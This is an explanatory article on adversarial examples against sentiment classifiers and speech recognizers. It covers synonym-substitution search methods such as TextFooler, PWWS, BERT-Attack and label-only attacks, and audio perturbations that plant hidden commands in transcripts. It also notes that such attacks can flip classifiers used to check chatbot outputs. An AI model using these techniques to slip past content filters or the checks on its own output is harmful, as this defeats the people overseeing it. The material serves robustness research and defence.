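# Synonym-substitution and imperceptible-noise attacks on sentiment classifiers and speech recognizers

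## What does it mean to fool a text classifier or a speech recognizer?

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative, and a speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text. Both are usually neural networks, which learn their task from large collections of examples. An attacker can often make either one give a wrong answer by changing the input very slightly, a weakness researchers have studied since the mid-2010s. The attacker usually replaces a word with a near-synonym in text, or adds faint noise to sound.

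The movie review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is plainly negative about the film. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) changed "film" to "films", and a classifier's label went from negative to positive. Carlini's web page of sound clips, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a recording that a speech recognizer transcribes as "without the dataset the article is useless". After Carlini added a little noise, the transcript became "okay google browse to evil dot com". The noise is subtle, but he says a close listener can hear it.

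### The definition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model's output changes although a person would still give the original answer. The model under attack is the victim model, and the change to the input is the perturbation. Write $f$ for the victim's answer, $h$ for a person's answer, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the altered one. The victim starts out right, so $f(x)=h(x)$, and the attacker needs

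$$f(x')\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad h(x')=h(x).$$

Without the condition on $h$, the definition would count even correct label changes as fooling the classifier. For example, changing "skip the film" to "see the film" should change the label.

An attack program may test hundreds of altered versions of one review. Because $h$ is a person, who can't read them all as the program runs, researchers substitute something a computer can check. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, list an unchanged human prediction as their first requirement, but the condition in their algorithm, TextFooler, is that a computed similarity between $x'$ and $x$ stays above a threshold. Morris and colleagues require a successful example to fool the model and satisfy linguistic constraints, for instance on meaning and grammar. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), likewise defines adversarial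 examples by their similarity to the original sample.

These substitutes can fail. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, asked people whether altered movie reviews kept their original label. They said yes for 93% of the reviews altered by the paper's own attack and 69% of those altered by TextFooler. By the definition above, close to a third of the TextFooler outputs in that sample were not adversarial examples.

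For sound, the condition on human listeners can be lenient or strict. The lenient test requires only that a listener still hears the original words, perhaps with some hiss behind them. The strict test requires that a listener cannot tell the two recordings apart. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) ran the strict test in *Houdini*. About 100 people heard an original clip and its altered version, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which it was. They could distinguish 53.73% of the altered clips, where guessing would give 50%. Text has no strict version, because a reader comparing two different strings of words can always see that they differ.

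### From words to a label

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an early classifier of reviews. Its dictionary has 10,000 frequent words and one catch-all entry for everything else. The classifier replaces each word of a review with its embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. A recurrent network processes these vectors in order while keeping a memory of the earlier ones, and another layer averages the results over the whole review. The last layer turns that average into two probabilities.

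Embeddings also give attackers a way to measure likeness. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It also works for whole sentences, given a model that maps each sentence to a single vector. The embeddings an attacker uses to pick synonyms can differ from those in the model under attack.

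The final step of the classifier is a function called softmax. If the network computes a score $z_+$ for "positive" and $z_-$ for "negative", then

$$p_+=\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}}.$$

Scores of 1.2 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one output to another. With two labels, these are the inputs where both probabilities are 0.5. The margin is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability among the other labels, so a positive review with these scores has a margin of 0.46. An attack on a classifier is a search for a perturbation that makes the margin negative.

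The standard target in this literature is BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Researchers train it further on labelled reviews. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

Most of the test data comes from three collections of movie reviews. MR contains single sentences that average about 20 words, and those in SST-2 are similar in length. IMDB contains full reviews that average 215 words, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. BERT correctly labels about 86% of unaltered MR sentences and 92% of unaltered IMDB reviews.

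### From sound to a transcript

A recording reaches the recognizer as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings called samples. The usual rate is 16,000 samples per second, and each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The recognizer cuts the waveform into short frames and computes how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. These numbers are the spectral features. Cisse and colleagues used windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recognizer that works with 50 frames a second.

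For every frame, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and a blank. A decoder then looks for the most probable text. It merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Newer recognizers often output words or pieces of words one after another instead of a letter per frame, but they convert the waveform to spectral features and then to text in much the same way.

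A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, whereas DeepSpeech can assign any of $28^{50}$ symbol sequences (more than $10^{72}$) to one second of audio, and many of these reduce to different texts. A speech recognizer therefore has an enormous number of decision boundaries between transcripts.

### Two search spaces

The permitted replacements for a word are called its candidate set. Jin and colleagues settled on 50 replacements per word. With sets of that size, there are 1,000 ways to change exactly one word in a 20-word review, and a computer can try them all. If the attacker may change any number of words, there are about $10^{34}$ versions, which is too many to try.

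The attacker also can't move gradually toward the boundary, since there is no word halfway between "film" and "films". Papernot and colleagues computed the gradient, the direction in which a word's embedding would have to move to change the label fastest. But only a finite number of points in the embedding space correspond to actual words, so they had to use the dictionary word closest to that direction.

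Sound is far more accommodating. An attacker can shift every sample by a single unit on a scale that runs past 32,000. Digital audio is strictly speaking discrete too, but its steps are so fine that the methods for continuous quantities work. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the victim's score with respect to sample $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the change to that sample, then for small changes the score moves by roughly

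$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

With no single change larger than $\epsilon$, the sum can reach $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$ when every $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, because thousands of tiny changes then add up. In random noise of the same strength, the signs are mixed and most of the effect cancels. That is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call these perturbations "small but intentionally worst-case".

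### What the attacker can see and wants

With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's gradients, which in practice means having a copy of the model. With score-based access, which TextFooler uses, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output probabilities. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the final answer, like anyone dictating to a phone. NIST classifies both score-based and label-only attacks as black-box attacks.

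An attacker can also compute a perturbation without querying the target system. Cisse and colleagues altered audio clips using white-box access to their own recognizer, then played them to the Google Voice application, which also transcribed them badly.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. The two are the same for a sentiment classifier with two labels, because only one label is wrong, but they differ greatly for speech recognizers. Carlini and Wagner remark that getting "test sentense" instead of "test sentence" does little for an attacker. They count a targeted attack as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly.

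### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the attack finds a working perturbation, counting only inputs that the victim model originally got right. Some papers instead report the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. On MR, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT got 860 right before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack flipped 745 of 860, a success rate of 86.6%.

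That percentage means little without knowing how similar the altered text had to be to the original. Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler against their own BERT classifier on MR and measured a success rate of 72.4%. They accepted a flip only if the original and altered sentences' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas the altered MR reviews of Jin and colleagues averaged 0.65. The two classifiers were trained separately, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap, but differing constraints are a good reason to distrust comparisons of success rates across papers.

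Besides the success rate, papers usually report the share of words changed and the number of queries to the victim model. For BERT on MR, the attack changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a 20-word sentence. It needed an average of 166 queries on MR and 1,134 on the much longer IMDB reviews.

For recognizers the basic measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{\text{substituted}+\text{deleted}+\text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the reference}}.$$

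One of the clips that Cisse and colleagues played to Google Voice begins "Her bearing was graceful and animated". Google Voice transcribed the clean recording as "The bearing was graceful an animated", which has two wrong words out of six, an error rate of 33%. It transcribed the altered recording as "Mary was grateful then admitted", which has four substitutions and one deletion, an error rate of 83%. An untargeted attack tries to raise the error rate, so its result has to be compared with the recognizer's error rate on the clean recording.

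The strength of the noise is a matter of decibels, a logarithmic scale for ratios. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

The result is negative when the noise is quieter than the speech. Their first attack needed noise at −31 dB on average. Since $10^{-31/20}\approx 0.028$, the noise had about 2.8% of the speech's amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

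Many other papers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energy over the whole clip:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A larger signal-to-noise ratio means fainter noise. At 20 dB the noise has one hundredth of the speech's energy and, because energy grows with the square of amplitude, about a tenth of its amplitude. A clip at −31 dB on the first scale tends to have a signal-to-noise ratio below 31 dB, because speech has pauses and quiet consonants while the added noise may stay at full strength throughout.

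### Where the attacks came from, and who might use them

The idea started with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for pictures with hardly visible changes that a network misclassified. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them nearly unreadable, but tailored perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs or other training data. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues applied the idea to text. They made their classifier misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in 71, though with little regard for grammar. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". In 2017, Cisse and colleagues attacked speech recognizers.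 Word error rate is a count and has no useful gradient, so they built a smooth substitute for it. At their lowest noise level, attacks using this substitute produced 2.3 times the word error rate of attacks using the usual training objective. Their targeted attacks only worked toward phrases that sounded like the original, but Carlini and Wagner removed this limit a year later.

Many people have a reason to fool these systems. In the early 2000s, spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters. Xu and colleagues point out that text classifiers now screen for misinformation and check whether a chatbot is leaking sensitive data or giving financial advice, so someone who can reliably flip a label can get past those checks. They also describe an insider who uses access to the model to find the most effective words and passes them to others. A voice assistant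 that acts on what it transcribes is an obvious target for hidden commands. Speakers who want privacy could use the same technique, since Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. Developers can also attack their own classifiers to find failures and retrain before release.

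## How does an attacker find the synonyms that flip a sentiment label?

Even a short review has too many possible versions to try them all, so most attacks on sentiment classifiers shorten the search in the same way:

1. Build a candidate set for each word.
2. Rank the words by how strongly each one influences the victim model's output.
3. Start with the most influential word and try its candidates.
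4. Reject any version that fails a constraint, such as a minimum similarity to the original sentence.
5. Stop if the label flips. Otherwise keep the most damaging substitution and go on to the next word.

*TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library that splits every such attack into four parts. The goal function defines which model outputs count as a success, and the constraints limit which altered texts are allowed. The transformation generates possible changes, and the search method selects which of them to try. In the library's version of an attack called PWWS, for example, the goal is any wrong label, and the transformation swaps in synonyms from a dictionary. The constraints forbid changing a word twice or replacing stop words such as "the" and "of". The search goes through the words in order of importance.

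Published attacks usually differ in several of these parts at once, so a higher success rate needn't mean a better search.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of synonyms is WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by sense. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it in an attack called PWWS. In one example, changing "funny" to "laughable" flipped the classifier's label for a review from positive to negative. Names have no synonyms, so PWWS replaces a name with a common name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label.

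A dictionary lookup returns synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses the reviewer didn't mean. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, ran PWWS on movie reviews, and it changed "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill". Both adjectives can mean "extreme", but only "tremendous" is praise here. The classifier's changed label was correct, so this output isn't an adversarial example.

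Embeddings give longer lists, because every word has nearest neighbours. But ordinary embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attacker who wants to preserve a review's sentiment can't use a list that mixes synonyms with antonyms.

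Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found a way to separate them. They were working on dialogue systems, which must not confuse a request for a cheap restaurant with a request for an expensive one. Counter-fitting takes finished embeddings and moves them to reduce a cost. Let $d(u,v)=1-\cos(u,v)$ be the distance between two vectors, and let a prime mark a vector after the move. The cost is

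$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}}\max(0,\,1-d(u',v'))+\sum_{\text{synonyms}}d(u',v')+\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\max(0,\,d(u',v')-d(u,v)).$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, where the distance is 1 and the penalty disappears. The second pulls synonyms together. The third adds a penalty when pairs that started out close drift apart, which preserves what the embeddings had captured about words in neither the synonym list nor the antonym list.

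Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs to adjust GloVe's word vectors, which took under two minutes on a laptop. On a standard test, the correlation between GloVe's similarity rankings and human ones rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with about 0.78 for individual people. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" isn't a synonym, so attacks that use these vectors usually also require a candidate to have the same part of speech as the original word.

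A fixed list of neighbours is still the same whatever sentence the word appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where "broke" is a synonym of "poor" in the wrong sense. The paper's attack masks the word, uses BERT to compute a probability for every word that could fill the gap, and takes the 50 most probable words as candidates.

The words BAE suggests for a hidden word fit the grammar, but they may not mean the same thing as the original. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", "bad" fits just as well. BAE therefore checks part of speech and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. It can also insert a word next to an existing one.

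CLARE, an attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, also fills masks, using a relative of BERT called RoBERTa. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. If $\tilde{x}$ is the review with the mask in place and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the review with word $z$ in the gap, the candidate set is

$$\{z:\ p_{\text{RoBERTa}}(z\mid\tilde{x})>k\ \text{ and }\ \text{sim}(x,\tilde{x}_z)>\ell\}.$$

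Raising the thresholds $k$ and $\ell$ makes the output more fluent and closer to the original, but lowers the success rate.

The fourth source is BERT without a mask. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, point out that a masked word is hard to recover because "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat". They instead give BERT the complete sentence and take its most probable words at each position. Because the input includes the original word, the results tend to stay closer to it. A single pass also produces candidates for every position, whereas masking requires a separate pass for each word. The candidates still include antonyms, so BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to filter them out when attacking sentiment classifiers.

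Substitutes suggested by BERT read better than those found with counter-fitted word vectors. Given "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler, which uses the vectors, produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE, which uses BERT, produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Both changes flipped the label. When Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, TextFooler added 1.23 grammatical errors per review and BERT-Attack added 0.27.

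Fluent candidates don't necessarily flip more labels, though. In the same experiment, TextFooler succeeded on 77.0% of reviews and BERT-Attack on 71.8%. Garg and Ramakrishnan likewise found that TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR's single sentences to 30.7%, while BAE's replacements only cut it to 44.1%. They suspect that BERT's suggestions don't disturb a classifier built from BERT much. The two attacks did about equally well against an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, cutting its accuracy to 25.5% and 24.2%, which fits this explanation. When BAE could also insert words, it cut the BERT classifier's accuracy to 19.2%.

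### TextFooler's greedy search

TextFooler first scores the words. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label of $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the review without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is the drop in probability when the attacker deletes it:

$$I_i=p(x)-p(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If deleting a word flips the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two labels, this rise equals the drop in the original label's probability, so the score doubles. The ranking stays the same because a deletion that flips the label always causes a bigger drop than one that doesn't.

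TextFooler then skips the stop words and goes through the remaining words from highest to lowest score. For each word, it takes up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and drops those that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. It queries the victim model with each remaining version of the sentence. If any version flips the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the version with the lowest $p$, if that is lower than before, and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back.

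In this invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is gripping and the acting is fine" a 0.92 probability of being positive.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| fine | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| acting | 0.93 | −0.01 |

The search first replaces "gripping" with "engrossing", the substitute that gives the original label the lowest probability. It then tries to replace "fine" in the altered review. The part-of-speech check has already removed "penalty", a synonym of the noun "fine".

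| Substitution | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping → exciting | 0.95 | 0.94 | no help |
| gripping → fascinating | 0.94 | 0.90 | small drop |
| gripping → engrossing | 0.96 | 0.74 | kept |
| gripping → clutching | 0.71 | not queried | rejected as too different |
| fine → good | 0.94 | 0.83 | worse than before |
| fine → alright | 0.89 | 0.41 | flips the label |
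| fine → decent | 0.92 | 0.47 | flips the label, chosen |

The result is "The plot is engrossing and the acting is decent", which a person would still call positive. TextFooler chooses "decent" even though "alright" gives a lower positive probability, because it ranks the substitutes that flip the label only by similarity. The margin fell from 0.84 to 0.48 and then to −0.06. The attack used 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions (TextFooler scores stop words too) and six for substitutions.

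### How much does the order matter?

PWWS ranks words differently. For each word it first finds the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability the most. Call the resulting drop $\Delta P_i$. It then measures the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The score is

$$H_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\,\Delta P_i.$$

PWWS makes the chosen substitutions in order of $H_i$ until the label flips.

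Suppose that in the invented review the saliencies equal the deletion scores, and that both attacks have the same permitted candidates. Replacing only "gripping" lowers the probability by 0.18, and suppose replacing only "fine" with "alright" lowers it by 0.22. Leaving out the shared denominator, the scores are $e^{0.31}\times 0.18\approx 0.245$ and $e^{0.14}\times 0.22\approx 0.253$, so PWWS starts with "fine". TextFooler starts with "gripping" because it has the highest deletion score, even though replacing it lowers the probability less. Saliency has little effect in PWWS because it lies between −1 and 1, so the exponential can't change the weights by more than a factor of about seven.

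The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to rank the words before replacing them. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack. Ren and colleagues went through the longer IMDB reviews from first word to last, always using the most damaging synonym, until the label flipped. This left an LSTM with 3.6% accuracy after replacing 4.3% of the words. PWWS left it with 2.0% after replacing 3.4%, so the ranking hardly mattered. It mattered more for a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words. Working in reading order meant replacing 15.1% of the words, compared with only 3.8% for PWWS. Ranking seems to matter most when the attacker can change only a few words, because without that limit a search that reaches enough words will usually find the influential ones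 anyway.

BERT-Attack measures each word's importance by masking it instead of deleting it, then substitutes words greedily, as TextFooler does. CLARE scores edits instead of words, finding the replacement, insertion or merger at each position that most lowers the correct label's probability. It then applies these edits, starting with the most damaging.

Scoring the words takes at least one query per word, so longer reviews require more queries. On the 215-word IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack used 454 queries on average and TextFooler used 1,134. Scoring took roughly 215 queries in each attack, leaving about 240 for substitutions in BERT-Attack and 900 in TextFooler.

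### Estimating a swap from the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the loss $J$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the old and new words. The estimated effect of the swap is

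$$\Delta J\approx (e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i.$$

One run of the model and one gradient computation provide $g_i$ for every position. For a 215-word review with 50 candidates per word, this replaces 10,750 queries. Unlike the earlier gradient attack of Papernot and colleagues, HotFlip scores the actual swaps. It combines several swaps with beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial combinations and computes new gradients for each.

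Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly changed single letters. In their one test with whole words, they attacked a convolutional network trained on movie reviews from SST. They required a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the old and new words and made at most two swaps. The label flipped for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the network had classified correctly, and they concluded that such examples threatened word-level models less. Later attacks with more changes and looser limits flipped the labels of most reviews.

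The formula is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a word can be a large change in embedding space. Ren and colleagues tested an attack that used the same kind of estimate to choose among WordNet synonyms. It left their LSTM with 14.6% accuracy and replaced 12.6% of the words, while PWWS lowered accuracy much further and replaced far fewer words. An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid most of this loss in effectiveness by using the gradient to shortlist candidates and then running the model on each one.

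### Genetic search

A greedy search can miss the best combination of substitutions, because the best first substitution may not be part of it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps 60 altered versions of the review at a time and improves them for up to 20 generations.

The program creates each version in the first generation by replacing one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. It keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best, then uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. To make the next generation, it draws pairs of parents at random, favouring better versions. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and the program then replaces one more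 word in the same way. The best version of each generation carries over unchanged.

On IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, this attack flipped 97% of the reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy version that made the same kind of change flipped only 52% and changed 19% of the words. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and these and a few similar swaps changed the label from negative to positive.

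The method takes many queries. Sixty versions with four candidates each need about 240 queries per generation just to choose the changes. Li, Ma and colleagues later ran the genetic attack against BERT on 50 IMDB reviews. It used 6,493 queries per review, and BERT still classified 45.7% correctly.

Genetic search is still in use. The attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in its best case, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%. But the attack changed almost twice as many words as BAE and has no constraint on similarity or part of speech, so it isn't clear that the genetic search caused the larger drop.

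The table gives the results of the original sentiment experiments for all these attacks. For the genetic attack and CLARE, the accuracy after the attack is calculated from the success rate.

| Attack | Victim model | Reviews | Accuracy before → after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (words) | convolutional | SST | 2% of correct labels flipped | one or two words | – |
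| Genetic attack | LSTM | IMDB, shortened | 90% → about 3% | 14.7% | – |
| PWWS | LSTM | IMDB | 84.9% → 2.0% | 3.4% | – |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% → 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| BAE (replace and insert) | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% → 16.0% | – | – |
| CLARE | BERT | Yelp | 95.9% → about 19% | 10.3% | – |

Only TextFooler and BERT-Attack were tested on the same model and the same reviews. PWWS looks far stronger than either, but it was tested on an LSTM, which is an easier target, since TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB to 0.3%.

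### When the attacker sees only the label

When an attacker can see only the label, scoring words by deleting them is almost useless. Removing one word rarely flips the label, so nearly every word scores zero. Small changes flip the label only near the decision boundary, so an attacker can start with a version of the text that is already misclassified and work back toward the original.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, first did this with synonyms. They look for the altered review $x'$ that solves

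$$\max_{x'}\ \text{sim}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

The attack has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, changing up to 30% of the words.
2. Put original words back, starting with those whose return raises the similarity most, for as long as the label stays flipped.
3. Run a genetic search that keeps only versions with the flipped label and breeds the ones most similar to the original. A change consists of restoring an original word or, if that would undo the flip, finding a closer synonym.

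On IMDB reviews, the first stage alone changed 20.1% of the words, with an average similarity to the original of 0.60. Restoring words reduced the share changed to 6.0% and raised the similarity to 0.80, and the genetic search brought them to 3.1% and 0.89. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 1.1% on IMDB. On MR it fell from 86.0% to 7.4%, with 10.7% of the words changed.

These results are better than TextFooler's, although the attacker sees less. One reason is that TextFooler stops when the label first flips, while this attack keeps improving the text. This attack also sets no minimum sentence similarity and discards only outputs with more than a quarter of the words changed. Its average similarity was still slightly higher than TextFooler's.

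The drawback is the number of queries, which cost money and may expose the attacker. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on BERT under tight query limits. With 50 queries per MR review, the label-only attacks flipped 90.7% of the labels and TextFooler only 13.7%, since TextFooler uses about 20 queries for scoring before it tries any synonyms. A random start flips most labels quickly, and the label-only attacks use the remaining queries to repair the text. After 50 queries, the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues still had 31.0% of the words changed, compared with 14.0% for LBA.

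LBA saves queries by judging a version before submitting it. It picks one of the changed positions at random, inserts a random synonym and computes a score $\pi=A\cdot Q$. The factor $A$ is higher for positions that have often been among the changes in successful versions. The factor $Q$ combines similarity, the number of restored words, grammar and fluency. For a current version $x'$ and a proposal $x''$, LBA computes

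$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x'')\,g(x'\mid x'')}{\pi(x')\,g(x''\mid x')}\right),$$

where $g$ adjusts for the change in similarity. It queries the victim only if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number. The randomness occasionally lets a weaker version through, and the attack can return to any changed position later, so an early mistake isn't final as it is in a greedy search.

LBA's advantage shrinks as the query limit rises. At 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% of the words, while HQA-Attack, an earlier label-only method, changed 14.4%. Changing few words also doesn't guarantee a valid adversarial example. Guo and colleagues showed ten volunteers some of the altered reviews produced with 100 queries on MR. The volunteers gave the original label to LBA's versions 70.4% of the time and to the other label-only attacks' versions between 62.8% and 67.5% of the time.

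*PivotAttack* (2026) works outward from the original review instead of starting with a heavily altered text. It looks for the "pivot words" that keep the label from changing, and takes into account how words act together. In its experiments, it achieved higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

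## How often is a single word enough?

Attacks that are allowed to change many words often need to change only one. Xu and colleagues (*Expert Systems*, 2025) ran three earlier attacks on a BERT classifier and counted the words changed in each successful attack. On MR, 49.2% of TextFooler's successes changed a single word, as did 66.6% of BAE's and 66.2% of CLARE's. The shares were lower on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, at 17.0%, 35.8% and 38.6%. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful attacks on misinformation classifiers also replaced only one word.

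These are shares of successful attacks, not of all reviews. TextFooler flipped 72.4% of the MR reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so its one-word changes flipped 35.6% of the correctly labelled reviews. One word may be enough for more reviews than that, because TextFooler's greedy search never undoes a substitution. If the second substitution would have been enough by itself, the output still contains both.

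Xu and colleagues also noticed that the same words kept changing the classifier's output. Inserting "online" into business articles, for example, repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news. They therefore measured how many sentences each word in the vocabulary can cause the classifier to relabel.

### Kappa and rho

Take $n$ sentences that the classifier labels correctly and a vocabulary $V$. Let $A_{ij}=1$ if putting word $w_j$ in place of some word of sentence $i$ changes the label, and $A_{ij}=0$ if no position works. The measure $\kappa$ (kappa) is the share of sentences that a given word can flip:

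$$\kappa(w_j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{ij}.$$

The measure $\rho$ (rho) describes the whole classifier. It is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the label never flips, wherever the word goes:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i,j}(1-A_{ij})=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j\kappa(w_j).$$

So $\rho$ is 1 minus the average $\kappa$. Here is an invented case with three reviews and four words:

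| Review | never | delightful | carpet | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funny and moving film (positive) | flips | – | – | – |
| The jokes are tired and the plot drags (negative) | – | flips | – | – |
| A superb thriller (positive) | flips | – | flips | – |
| **κ** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average $\kappa$ is 1/3, so $\rho$ is 2/3, which matches the eight pairs out of twelve that don't flip. But a classifier with a high $\rho$ can still be easy to attack. Here, every review flips for at least one of the four words, so an attacker who could try all four would succeed on every review.

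Neither measure accounts for meaning. In the table's third review, replacing "superb", the only word that carried an opinion, with "carpet" flips the classifier's label. A person reading "A carpet thriller" wouldn't know whether it was positive or negative.

### Finding the flips without trying everything

AG News articles in these experiments average 43 words, and the vocabulary has about 20,000 words without punctuation and word fragments. Trying every word in every position of one article therefore takes about 860,000 classifier runs. Xu and colleagues did this for BERT to get exact values, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR. They estimated the values for everything else.

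The estimate resembles HotFlip's, but it starts from a masked word instead of the original one. Let $s_k$ be the sentence with a mask at position $k$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of $\log p(s_k)$ with respect to the mask's embedding. The estimated log-probability of the correct label with word $w$ in that position is

$$u_k(w)=\log p(s_k)+g_k\cdot(e_w-e_{\text{mask}}).$$

Suppose the masked review has a probability of 0.82 (logarithm −0.2), and the second term is −0.9 for some word. The sum is −1.1, a probability of 0.33, so the word looks likely to flip the label. The classifier runs only once per position, with one gradient computation each time, and each word then requires a single inner product.

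Since the estimate can be wrong, the program checks the promising substitutions on the real classifier in two phases:

1. It sorts all combinations of word and position by $u_k(w)$ and tests them from the lowest upward. It stops after $m$ failures in a row.
2. It then sorts the words by how many other sentences with the same label they have already flipped. It tests each word only in its most promising position, and again stops after $m$ failures in a row.

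The second phase catches words whose effect the gradient underestimates. Anything the program doesn't test counts as a failure, so it can only underestimate $\kappa$ and overestimate $\rho$. With $m=512$, it estimated $\rho$ to be 91.5% for AG News and 86.4% for MR, while the exact values were 90.9% and 83.8%. On MR, it missed roughly one flipping pair in six. A variant that computed gradients from the unmasked sentence gave a worse estimate for the same computing time.

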